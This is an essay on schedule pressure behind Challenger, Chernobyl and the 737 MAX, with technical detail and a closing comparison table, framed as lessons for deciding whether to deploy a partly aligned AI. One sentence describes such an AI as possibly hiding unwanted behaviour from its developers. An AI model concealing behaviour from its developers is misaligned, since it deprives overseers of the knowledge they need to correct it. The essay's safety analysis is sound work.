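# Schedule pressure behind the Challenger launch, the Chernobyl test and the Boeing 737 MAX, and what it implies for decisions about partly aligned AI

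## Three disasters and the decisions that preceded them

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Three months later, on 26 April, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its electrical equipment. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The machines had almost nothing in common, but in all three cases people working to a timetable had some sign of trouble beforehand and went ahead.

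A go-or-wait decision is a choice between proceeding now with a known doubt and delaying to learn more or repair the fault. A doubt is known if somebody in the organisation had it, even if the person who decided did not. Delay usually has drawbacks. Schedule pressure arises when a rival, a customer, a superior or one's own earlier promises create those drawbacks and they bear on a safety decision. Judging how much this pressure explains is hard and requires first knowing what broke in each case and what a delay would have achieved.

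### Challenger

A shuttle launched using its own three engines and two solid-fuel rocket boosters, one on each side of a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the booster motors in Utah and sent them by rail in segments to Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews stacked four segments to make each motor. The joints they assembled there were called field joints. At each one, the lower rim of one segment (the tang) fit into a slot in the upper rim of the segment below (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the circumference and sealed the gap between the two pieces of steel. The primary ring was the first exposed to the hot gas, and the secondary ring was a backup.

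The seal relied on gas pressure as well as on the rings being squeezed between the metal parts. A layer of putty lay between the rings and the burning propellant. At ignition, the designers expected the rising gas pressure to drive the putty forward like a piston, compress the air ahead of it and force the primary ring firmly into the gap. This had to happen fast, because the same pressure also made the joint flex and the gap widen. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the gap at the primary ring grew by as much as 0.029 inches. It opened fastest at 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and had opened almost completely by 600. Ideally, the gas would have pressed the ring into the gap within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds.

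Cold disrupted this timing because cold rubber springs back slowly after compression, leaving an opening as the steel moves away. An O-ring at 75°F (24°C) regained its shape five times as quickly as one at 30°F (−1°C). The air at launch was 36°F (2°C), fifteen degrees colder than at any previous launch, and the Commission estimated that the coldest point on the failed joint was about 28°F. The joint was also tight because its segments had grown slightly through earlier use. The average gap between them was only 0.004 inches, and the steel pressed the ring against all three walls of its groove, so gas could not easily get behind the ring to push it into place. In small-scale tests after the accident, rings with a 0.004-inch gap did not seal at 25°F, were unreliable at 40°F and 50°F, and sealed consistently only at 55°F.

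The Commission blamed the loss of *Challenger* on "a faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors", and temperature was one of six. The putty was another source of trouble. In one test at 75°F it held the pressure back from the primary ring for about half a second, and at 20°F similar putty held it back for 1.9 seconds, by which time a real joint would have opened fully. Water may also have frozen in the joint, since about seven inches of rain had fallen on the shuttle while it stood on the pad. Other joints on both boosters had much the same gaps and temperatures, and nobody knows whether they were damaged. A warmer morning would have reduced the risk but not removed it, since earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, including some launched in warm weather.

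Smoke puffed from the rearmost field joint of the right-hand booster less than a second after ignition. The leak then stopped, or became invisible to the cameras, until a flame appeared at about 58 seconds. The escaping gas burned into the external tank, and the vehicle began to break up at about 73 seconds.

Senior NASA officials had formal authority over the launch. Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, chaired the highest readiness review, and a Mission Management Team took over responsibility for the shuttle 48 hours before launch. On 27 January the team called off that day's attempt because of crosswinds and set the next for 9:38 the following morning. Thiokol's engineers saw the overnight forecast and recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. In a teleconference that evening, managers from NASA's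 Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's management reversed it. A handful of managers below the officials with formal authority had in effect made the decision about the O-rings. According to the Commission, the officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, and would very probably have waited had they known all the facts.

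Waiting would have meant keeping *Challenger* on the pad at least until the joints warmed up, perhaps a day or so. But the managers on the telephone were also weighing a possible rule for later launches. A limit of 53°F, once accepted, would have applied to every launch in cold weather until somebody redesigned the joint or produced evidence that it could withstand the cold.

### Chernobyl

In a nuclear reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, some of which split more atoms in a chain reaction. Neutrons split atoms far more readily once a material called the moderator has slowed them down. In the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type used at Chernobyl, the moderator is graphite, with the blocks arranged in a stack 7 metres high and about 12 metres across. Nearly 1,700 vertical tubes run through the stack. Most contain fuel, and pumps drive water up through them to carry off the heat. The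 water boils as it rises, and the steam turns two turbines. Operators slow the reaction by lowering rods of boron carbide, which strongly absorbs neutrons, and speed it up by raising them.

Water also absorbs neutrons, though more weakly, and this led to the RBMK's chief weakness. When water in the tubes turned to steam, the core lost some of its absorber while the graphite kept slowing neutrons. The reaction then sped up, producing more heat and more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles in the coolant "voids", and a reactor that behaves this way has a positive void coefficient. The RBMK did not have one with fresh fuel, because its designers had placed extra fixed absorbers in the core. As the fuel burned, the plants removed those absorbers, and the coefficient changed from negative to positive.

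At normal power, other effects outweighed that of the steam, so a small rise in power tended to correct itself, but at low power the steam could outweigh them. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor was dangerously unstable at 30 per cent of full power and below. Part of the reason is that a reactor at low power makes little steam, so little cooled water returns from the turbines, and the water entering the bottom of the core is already close to boiling. A slight rise in power can then produce a great deal of steam at once. The operators also had less information at low power. Below a tenth of full power they had no working instruments inside the core, and the detectors outside it could not show how the reaction varied from top to bottom. This mattered because the core was so large that its upper and lower halves could behave almost like separate reactors.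 The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1992) remarked in *The Chernobyl Accident*, its revised account of the disaster, that an operator in this position had to rely mainly on experience and intuition.

Xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons extremely strongly, made matters worse. Most of it forms some hours after fission, as radioactive iodine decays. While a reactor runs steadily at high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. If operators reduce the power, xenon keeps forming from the earlier fission, but fewer neutrons remain to destroy it. The xenon builds up and suppresses the reaction, so the operators have to withdraw control rods to keep the reactor going.

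Withdrawing nearly all the control rods from an RBMK made the void coefficient more strongly positive. It also left the rods too far out to cut the power quickly in an emergency, since they took 18 seconds to travel all the way in. According to the IAEA, the Chernobyl operators understood neither effect. The rods also had a design fault. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing section, and when they were fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay in the channel beneath the graphite. As a rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which had been absorbing neutrons at the bottom of the core. The resulting initial rise in power is called the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

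The test had a safety purpose. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so the cooling pumps must keep running even if the station loses its electricity supply. The backup diesel generators need time to start. The RBMK's chief designer proposed powering the pumps in the meantime from the turbine's generator, which the heavy rotor would keep turning for a while after its steam was cut off. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA published with its own, considered that this should be tested before a unit enters service, but Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without the test. The plant had tried the idea several times since 1982, and in 1985 the voltage still fell too quickly. Engineers then developed new voltage regulators and arranged to test them on 25 April 1986, just before Unit 4 shut down for maintenance.

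The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat, a little over a fifth of full power. After the power collapsed during the night and xenon kept it low, the staff ran the test at 200 megawatts. As the turbine slowed, the pumps it powered also slowed, and more of the cooling water turned to steam. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged to between 140 and 400 times the normal maximum, according to an estimate in Nuclear Engineering International, and the burst of steam threw aside the 2,000-tonne slab on top of the reactor. The trigger for the surge remains uncertain. The IAEA thought that steam from the falling water flow had probably contributed, and that the entry of the shutdown rods was probably decisive.

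One worker died in the explosion and another a few hours later. Nuclear Engineering International counts 29 further deaths as an immediate consequence, 28 of them from acute radiation poisoning. It also counts nine children who died of thyroid cancer and 19 other people who died of various causes between 1987 and 2004. Those figures leave out cancers in the wider population, which have only been estimated.

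When the staff found that they could not reach the planned power, they had to decide whether to run the test anyway or abandon it and shut down the reactor. The decision was up to the people on duty under Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, who was supervising the test. Soviet rules did not require the plant to get approval for such a test from the reactor's designers or the regulator, so no outside body had a say. Waiting would have had milder consequences than in the other two cases, because the unit was about to close for maintenance anyway. The test, already more than two years overdue, would have been delayed until the turbine next ran.

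### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The MAX, its twelfth variant, came half a century later. Boeing gave it larger engines so that it would burn less fuel. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. When the plane's nose was already high, the engine casings produced extra lift that tended to push it higher. This could lead to a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

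Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). An angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage, measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down without pilot input.

The aircraft had two of these vanes, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used the reading from only one at a time. If that vane failed and reported a steep angle in ordinary flight, the software pushed the nose down. The pilots could raise it again with a switch on the control column, but some seconds after they let go of the switch, MCAS would respond to the same false reading and push the nose down again. The cycle could go on until the crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser or lost control of the aircraft. Boeing had assumed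 that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, and it had removed references to MCAS from the material it gave them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) lists faulty assumptions about pilots' responses among the causes of the crashes. How much responsibility the crews bear is still in dispute.

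Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, and an Indonesian diver later died during the recovery work. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

The 737 MAX case involved several go-or-wait decisions, spread over years, some before the Lion Air crash and some after it.

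Before the first crash, the FAA had judged the 737 MAX fit to enter service. It approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017 with an amended type certificate, which covers changes to an existing design rather than a wholly new aircraft. The decision was formally the FAA's, but the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and Boeing made the choices that mattered most for MCAS: whether the software should compare both vanes, what to tell pilots, and how much training to require. A doubt was on record at Boeing, since one of its test pilots had met a "catastrophic" outcome in a trial of MCAS in which the response took ten seconds. Waiting at this stage would have meant redesigning the system or training pilots to deal with its failure, and probably delivering the aircraft later.

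After the Lion Air crash, the FAA and Boeing had to decide whether to keep flying an aircraft already in service, although any airline could have parked its own planes and any national regulator could have closed its airspace to them. The doubt was now much more serious, because a MAX had crashed in a way that a false sensor reading could cause. The FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, Boeing worked on a software change, and the fleet continued to carry passengers. Waiting would have meant grounding every MAX until the change was ready, at great expense to Boeing and its customers. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after the crash in Ethiopia.

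Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House Committee replied, in a report written by its Democratic staff, that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months proved the regulations defective. That argument has force even if one doesn't accept everything in the report, because compliance showed only that Boeing was allowed to proceed and didn't settle whether it should have.

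### Partly aligned AI

A partly aligned AI mostly does what its developers intend but has shown, or may hide, behaviour they do not want. Its developers have to decide whether to go ahead with training it further, using it or releasing it, or to wait. The three disasters can inform those decisions only to the extent that the pressures and failures behind them would also occur inside an AI company.

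## How NASA's flight-rate promises became pressure to launch

The schedule pressure on Challenger's launch grew out of promises NASA had made to get the shuttle built. In 1969, soon after the first Moon landing, a group chaired by the Vice President proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle to serve it and, in the more expensive versions, an expedition to Mars. President Nixon would not spend on the scale of the Apollo programme and put off the station, so the shuttle became NASA's main project. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986), the phrase "routine, economical access to space" guided its development.

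The design best suited to that aim had two reusable stages, each with its own crew, and would have cost $10–13 billion to develop. Congress and the White House budget office disliked the price. By early 1972 NASA had a $6.2 billion version with a disposable fuel tank and solid-fuel boosters. It chose solid fuel because the boosters would cost less to develop, although liquid-fuel ones might have cost less to run. NASA had thus accepted higher running costs but still had to make each flight cheap, which meant flying often.

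The shuttle programme had fixed costs of about $1.2 billion a year, because NASA had to keep a large trained workforce and its launch facilities between flights, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). Each additional flight cost only about $60 million. The average flight therefore cost $210 million at eight flights a year and would cost $110 million at 24. The committee pointed out that the lower average allowed NASA to charge its customers less but saved the taxpayer nothing, since 24 flights cost more in total than eight.

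NASA repeatedly cut its targets for shuttle flights and still missed them. One early plan called for a launch every week. In 1976 NASA forecast 49 flights for fiscal 1984 and 58 for fiscal 1985. In August 1983, six weeks before fiscal 1984 began, it planned nine flights for the first year and 12 for the second, but it flew only four and eight. In 1985 it published a projection of 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in calendar year 1985, with difficulty, and scheduled 15 for 1986, which the Rogers Commission doubted it could have flown.

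### What "operational" meant

The shuttle landed from its fourth flight on 4 July 1982, and NASA declared it "operational" after cutting the planned test flights from six to four. From the fifth flight on, cargo requirements took precedence over testing the vehicle. On the day of the landing, President Reagan announced that the shuttle would be the country's primary launch system for both civil and military missions, and that the first priority was to make it "fully operational and cost-effective".

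NASA was soon using the word "operational" to win support for its next project. In September 1983 its Administrator, James Beggs, argued that work on a space station could start at any time because the shuttle was now operational. Admitting afterwards that the shuttle was still experimental would have weakened that case. The label also led people to expect the shuttle to keep to its timetable, whereas they would expect an experimental vehicle to stay on the ground while engineers studied anything odd.

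The Commission thought that managers may have forgotten, partly because of past success, that the shuttle was still in development. The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that the shuttle was not operational in the sense airlines or the military use the word, because every flight needed its own preparations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, doubted that launching would become as routine as airline travel in its readers' lifetimes.

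Staff who had once prepared one flight at a time now had to prepare several at once. They checked and rechecked everything, which suited a test vehicle but was too slow for 24 flights a year. To speed this up safely, experts had to work out which steps they could standardise or automate, but they were busy with the next flights. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston, wanted a tool to forecast how a change to one flight would affect the others. He told the Commission that everybody had been too busy to put one in place.

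### What the flight rate used up

NASA had two simulators in which crews practised launch, orbit and re-entry. Studies put the simulators' limit at 12 to 15 flights a year, so the 1986 schedule would have used their full capacity. Challenger's crew began simulator training for their own mission nine weeks before launch, two weeks late, and then averaged nearly 49 hours of training a week. They still exceeded the required hours, but later crews might not have. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield expected that somebody would soon have to demand a delay because a crew was not trained.

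Late cargo changes made the crowding worse. When customers asked to move a satellite to another flight, NASA generally agreed, and it never imposed the penalties it could have. One such request altered four flights. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at Johnson, told the Commission "I am working on chicken eggs" and complained that minor late items took up more than half his time and kept him from working on the rocket stages that carried satellites to higher orbits.

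Spare parts ran short because NASA had put off buying them. By early 1986 it had received about 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed to support 12 flights a year. In October 1985 it had cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers at Johnson required for the logistics of the orbiters, the winged craft that carry the crew. Deferring $11.2 million of purchases in one year would also have cost about three times as much over the next two.

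Technicians made up the shortage by taking parts from other orbiters. For Challenger's last flight they took 45 of about 300 required parts, ranging from bolts to a fuel cell. For the flight before it they took 85, according to the House committee, compared with an average of 14 in 1984 and 1985. Each swap meant working on two orbiters, and technicians could damage something on either one. Kennedy's director of shuttle engineering thought the shortage would have brought the programme "to our knees" in the spring of 1986, when all four orbiters would have been in use and there would have been none to borrow from.

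The extra work fell on people who were already working long hours. At Lockheed, the contractor that prepared the shuttles at Kennedy, overtime rose from 5.3 per cent in April 1984 to 13.9 per cent in January 1986. Many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. One team leader worked 96.5 hours in one week and 94 the next, and an electrician worked 50 night shifts without a day off. Lockheed required a director's approval for more than 20 hours of overtime in a week, but the Commission's staff examined the records of about 2,450 employees and found 2,512 weeks above that threshold in about three months. Kennedy kept overtime records for accounting and had no system for monitoring overtime as a safety matter.

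On 6 January 1986, tired operators made a mistake that could have endangered the orbiter Columbia's flight, the last before Challenger's. Less than five minutes before the scheduled lift-off, a failed microswitch on a valve produced error messages at a console in the launch control centre. The operators misread them and pressed "Continue" when they should have overridden the automatic sequence by hand, so the vent and drain valves opened too early. About 18,000 pounds (8 tonnes) of liquid oxygen drained from the external tank, and nobody noticed. The countdown stopped 31 seconds before lift-off only because the oxygen flow had chilled an engine inlet below its permitted temperature.

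The launch team could have granted a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed despite an unmet safety requirement. Columbia might then have failed to reach its planned orbit. The operators had been at the console for eleven hours, on their third 12-hour night shift. Lockheed named fatigue as a major factor in its incident report.

These shortages did not cause the O-ring joint to fail. The Commission found that the assembly and preparation of Challenger at the launch site played no part in the accident, and it deliberately drew no conclusions about working hours. The shortages still matter to the decision to launch, because an agency short of spare parts, simulator time and rested staff cannot easily make up a lost day, so each delay sets its schedule back further.

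### Less time to learn from each flight

Flying more often also meant that NASA knew less about the previous flight when it reviewed the next one. NASA held the top-level readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while Columbia, which had finally taken off three days earlier, was still in orbit. Engineers finished inspecting Columbia's boosters on 19 January. They found an O-ring eroded by hot gas in one of the left booster's field joints and other O-ring problems in the nozzles of both boosters. Marshall had this information for a review on the day before Challenger's launch, but the top-level review was already over, and nobody had discussed the booster joints at it.

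Columbia had also come back with badly damaged brakes. The manager responsible for the brakes heard about the damage on 27 January but didn't learn how serious it was until 30 January, two days after Challenger's launch. Challenger was supposed to land in Florida, where NASA had suspended landings after a shuttle burst a tyre there in April 1985.

NASA's targets would have made this overlap normal. As the House committee explained, 24 flights a year would leave about two weeks between launches, and the readiness review took place about two weeks before a launch. Managers would therefore have met around the time the previous shuttle took off, before anyone could examine the returned hardware. They could have applied any lesson from that flight to the next one only as a last-minute change.

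The news about Columbia's O-rings probably would not have stopped Challenger by itself, since NASA had seen such damage before and had repeatedly waived the launch constraint it imposed in response. The lack of time probably did more harm over the preceding months, when NASA kept flying while it followed a 27-month plan to correct the joint. The House committee believed that without the pressure to fly, the programme might have stopped months earlier to redesign the joint or at least understand it.

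### The January delays and the May deadline

NASA first scheduled Challenger's last mission for July 1985, but cargo changes pushed it to late January 1986. Managers then moved the launch from 22 to 23 January to fit in a final set of simulations, and later to the 25th and the 26th, mainly because the late launch of the shuttle Columbia had left Kennedy with work to finish. On the evening of the 25th, they called off the next day's attempt because of the forecast. On the 27th, the crew were already strapped in when technicians had to deal with a faulty hatch handle. Crosswinds rose while they worked and ended the attempt.

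Much of this looks like caution. Even on the 28th, managers allowed an extra hour for ice on the launch pad to melt, although the House committee thought it imprudent to launch with the ice that remained. In *Challenger's Final Voyage*, the journalist William Harwood quotes Jesse Moore, who chaired the readiness review, denying on 26 January that schedule pressure would lead NASA to take risks: "We'll sit on the ground until we all believe it's safe to fly." He may well have meant it, but he was promising to follow the existing flight rules, which set a limit for crosswinds and none for the temperature of the O-rings. High winds stopped a launch without much argument, while the engineers who were worried about the cold had to make their case in a teleconference.

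NASA also faced a fixed deadline in May. Two spacecraft, NASA's Galileo and the European Space Agency's Ulysses, were to leave for Jupiter on separate shuttle flights. If either missed its launch window in May or early June, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Challenger was due to carry one of them in May, so each delay in January left less time to prepare the orbiter.

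The May deadline most clearly affected the safety of Centaur, the rocket stage that would carry each spacecraft onward from the shuttle. If a shuttle had to turn back soon after launch, it would need to dump Centaur's volatile propellants overboard, and reviewers still had doubts about how to do that. The final safety review was slipping towards February, and NASA had granted several waivers and was considering others. NASA planned safety improvements for a later, military version of Centaur but, because of the rush, did not approve them for the first two Centaurs, so the May crews would have flown with less protection. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to make those improvements.

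### Outside pressure

After the accident a rumour spread that NASA had launched in the cold so that the crew could speak live during President Reagan's State of the Union address that evening. The story was plausible because Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was on board. The Commission questioned everybody who had played a key part in the launch decision, and all of them swore that no outsider had intervened. The people who would have arranged a broadcast told its investigators that none had been planned. NASA's practice supports these denials, which prove little by themselves. It scheduled no such link-ups in the first 48 hours after a launch, and the flight plan put McAuliffe's two televised lessons on the fourth day. The Commission concluded that NASA officials had made the decision without outside intervention or pressure.

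The House committee nevertheless listed the administration, Congress and itself among those who had helped create the pressure. The admission is more credible because the committee had authorised the shuttle's funds and so had reason to go easy on itself.

Both findings can be true. The Commission asked whether anybody outside NASA had interfered in one launch decision, while the committee asked where the flight rate had come from. Congress and the White House had wanted the shuttle to launch most of the Western world's payloads at prices competitive with rivals such as Europe's Ariane rocket. By January 1986 NASA had made that policy its own timetable, so managers could feel pressed by the timetable and still swear truthfully that no outsider had pressured them.

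Politicians also added to the workload more directly. NASA made late changes to add Senator Jake Garn to a flight in 1985 and Representative Bill Nelson, a member of the House committee, to Columbia's flight in January 1986. Columbia's crew was already full, so Gregory Jarvis, a Hughes Aircraft engineer, had to give up his place and moved to Challenger with his experiments. Nicholson told the Commission that his staff had complained about late changes, but that their concerns carried little weight against "the political aspects of the decision".

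Investigators differed over how much harm the pressure had done. The Commission wrote that the need to meet commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The House committee held that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launch operations. NASA's *Mission Planning and Operations Team Report* (1986) was milder than either, calling the 1986 milestones "a difficult goal" and advising the agency to reassess its flight-rate buildup before flying again. In July 1986 NASA told the President that it would determine the "maximum achievable safe flight rate". The House committee objected that flying at the maximum would again leave no margin for unforeseen hardware problems.

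## Rival companies and internal deadlines as sources of pressure

NASA could change the schedule that put pressure on its managers, and often did. A company with a competitor has less freedom, because delaying its own product doesn't stop the competitor from selling. Boeing was in that position when it developed the 737 MAX. The Chernobyl plant had no competitor, but some writers have blamed deadlines there too.

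### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with new engines. Airbus promised fuel savings of up to 15 per cent. Boeing did not at first intend to follow. Since 2005 it had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737 Next Generation (NG), the version it was then building. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

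American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, changed Boeing's mind. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive called Boeing's to warn that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, according to a New York Times account that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure repeats. On 20 July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them neos. It also promised to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 with new engines, which Boeing had not yet confirmed it would build. At the end of August Boeing launched the re-engined 737 with commitments from five customers for 496 aircraft.

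Re-engining the 737 saved Boeing money as well as time. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, put the cost of developing a new aircraft in 2011 at about $10 billion and the cost of re-engining the 737 at about $3 billion. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, according to the economist William Lazonick. Boeing could not have counted on that money in 2011, but while it was developing the MAX it could probably have afforded more testing or a later delivery, despite competition with Airbus.

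### How each promise narrowed the design

Boeing chose to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new airframe around them. It then had to correct the engines' effect on the old airframe, which led to MCAS.

Boeing's promises about training narrowed the choices further. When pilots move from one version of an aircraft to another, the regulator decides how much extra training they need. Boeing wanted the regulator to require no more than 16 hours, none of it in a flight simulator. Simulator sessions would have added to the airlines' costs, so not needing them was a selling point for the MAX.

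Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX, had a version of this promise in its contract. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX delivered if its pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably, whatever the reason. Under a separate term, Boeing would reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first ten hours if the FAA required simulator sessions or more than ten hours of training.

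The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made a profit of $12–15 million on each MAX, so paying Southwest $1 million per aircraft would have taken less than a tenth of the profit on a typical one. Southwest had 34 MAXs when regulators grounded the fleet, so Boeing would have owed it $34 million by then. Boeing probably had more to lose with other airlines, since a simulator requirement would have made the MAX less attractive to any customer that already flew 737s.

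Boeing made the promise to Southwest a month before it applied to the FAA to certify the aircraft. In July 2014 it announced publicly that pilots would not need simulator training, more than two years before the FAA decided whether they would. In May 2015, FAA staff still thought that several of the MAX's systems, though not MCAS, would require it. By then Boeing would have found it awkward to back down. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 had warned in February that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators. Boeing's assurances may have made the shortage worse, since airlines had little reason to order simulators they did not expect to need.

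Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Boeing left out synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from other measurements and so provides a check on faulty sensors. Including it would have cost money and might have led the FAA to require simulator sessions. In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe the MCAS software as part of an existing trim function, partly to limit its effect on training. Teaching pilots in a simulator to deal with a failed MCAS would have needed no new hardware on the aircraft, but Boeing had told airlines they could avoid simulator training.

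It is less clear that the training promise made Boeing rely on a single angle-of-attack vane. Software could have compared the two vanes without giving pilots anything new to do. But if MCAS had switched itself off when the vanes disagreed, Boeing might have had to tell pilots that the system existed. The training promise could therefore have discouraged Boeing from using the second vane, but Boeing could have preferred a cheaper or simpler design anyway.

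Boeing resisted simulator training for MAX pilots even when a customer wanted it. Soon after the FAA certified the plane in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot talked one airline out of requiring simulator sessions for its pilots. He later boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Competition for customers can explain why Boeing first offered to spare airlines the training, but hardly why it argued with one that was willing to pay for it. By then, avoiding simulator training had become a goal of Boeing's own. The company gave up that goal in January 2020, after both crashes, when it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

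### Countdown clocks

Boeing's employees felt the competition with Airbus largely through their own company's schedule. Senior managers put countdown clocks in their conference room to remind people working on the MAX of upcoming development dates. In WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Rick Larsen, the Democrat who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, argues that the clocks were a message to employees to put production deadlines ahead of safety.

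The clocks are weak evidence for that, because most large projects have milestones and a clock does not show what happened when an engineer asked for more time. The restricted stock options that Boeing gave Teal when the MAX first flew in January 2016 are also weak evidence, because the milestone they rewarded was an engineering achievement too.

Messages about Boeing's MAX simulators, which were still used in routine pilot training, are more direct. In April 2018 an employee wrote that the schedule had left no time to correct faults. In May an employee complained that managers were pushing ahead without seeing that a delay would cost less than the consequences. But both messages were about the simulators, and were written more than a year after the FAA had approved the aircraft. Boeing replied that it was confident all its MAX simulators worked effectively.

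Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report. Their senior member, Sam Graves, accused the Democrats of deciding at the outset that the system was broken and working backwards from there. His objection does little to weaken the evidence from the orders, the Southwest contract or the emails, which came from the companies themselves. It is stronger against the committee's judgement that commercial goals undermined safety, because that judgement depends on a view of what Boeing would have done with more time.

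### Chernobyl and the Soviet plan

The Soviet state decided how much generating capacity its ministries should build and by when, and Chernobyl had no rival company competing for its customers. In September 1966 the government approved a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from RBMK reactors.

The choice of reactor for Chernobyl resembles Boeing's decision to keep the 737. According to the Soviet commission whose report the IAEA published with its own, planners compared three types and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries approved a gas-cooled design in 1968 but switched to the RBMK the following year because its equipment was easier to obtain.

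Macleod (2016), in *Chernobyl*, an article for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, goes further, arguing that speed of construction mattered more than anything else. Only one Soviet factory could make the large steel vessels that a pressurised-water reactor needed, whereas builders could assemble much of an RBMK on site. Speed plausibly explains why the ministries cared about available equipment, but the commission's account establishes only that they did.

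There is less evidence about Unit 4 itself. The plant first tried to power cooling pumps from a slowing turbine on Unit 3 in 1982. The generator could not supply suitable current for long enough, and the engineers concluded that its regulating equipment needed improvement. This feature had already failed on the neighbouring unit when Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without its own test.

The Soviet commission gives no reason when it records the missing test. Macleod writes that the plant bypassed some of the tests because the unit had to start before the end of 1983 to meet an energy production target, but she cites no source. The December date fits her explanation, because Soviet plans ran by the calendar year, but a reactor could also be ready in December by chance. The IAEA wrote that Soviet regulators were too weak to counter "pressures for production". This judgement on the country's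 nuclear industry makes Macleod's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it for Unit 4.

Macleod also retells a story from Grigori Medvedev, a Soviet nuclear engineer, about a Kremlin meeting in 1986 on another nuclear plant. The original plan was for the plant to start in December, but the project's sponsors demanded May. When the project manager said August at the earliest, they sidelined him. The plant started in December. If the story is accurate, a superior could impose an impossible date but could not make equipment arrive any sooner. Staff under such pressure can save time only on steps that can be skipped, such as testing what happens to a reactor's cooling pumps in a power cut, because the reactor can run for years without that test.

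The argument that staff were in a hurry during the Chernobyl test in April 1986 rests mainly on the dates of the attempts. These came in 1982, 1984, 1985 and 1986, so staff may have expected to wait about a year for another maintenance shutdown if they missed this one. That would have been a reason to finish the test that night, but it does not show that anyone in the control room thought this way or that anyone above them had demanded a result.

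### NASA and Ariane

NASA faced pressure from both a rival and its own plan. It may have given in to late cargo changes without charging penalties partly because annoyed customers could take their satellites to its competitor, Ariane.

Competition from Europe's Ariane rocket had helped to make frequent flights seem necessary, but the timetable that managers faced in January 1986 was NASA's own. NASA's flight targets were already far higher in 1976, before Ariane had flown, so Ariane does not explain them. It also had nothing to do with the May launch window, the one date that NASA could not change in January 1986.

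### Who could have waited

The three cases are easier to compare if we ask who set the date, who could have moved it, whom a delay would have hurt and how, and whether one party could have waited alone. Chernobyl needs two rows because the decisions to put Unit 4 into service and to run the test involved different people and different kinds of evidence.

| Decision | Who set the date | Who could move it | What delay would have cost, and to whom | Could one party wait alone? |
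|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying and delivering the MAX | Boeing, in response to Airbus and its own customers | Boeing, or the FAA by withholding approval | Lost orders for Boeing; late aircraft for airlines | Yes, but Airbus would have kept selling |
| Launching *Challenger* | NASA | NASA, but not the May launch window | Less time for NASA to prepare for May; later flights for its customers | Yes, perhaps losing some customers to Ariane |
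| Putting Unit 4 into service | State planners, if Macleod is right | Not established | A missed production target for the plant and its superiors, if she is right | Not established |
| Running the 1986 test | The plant | The plant, or the grid controller in Kiev, who had already delayed it by nine hours | Another wait for the staff | Yes |

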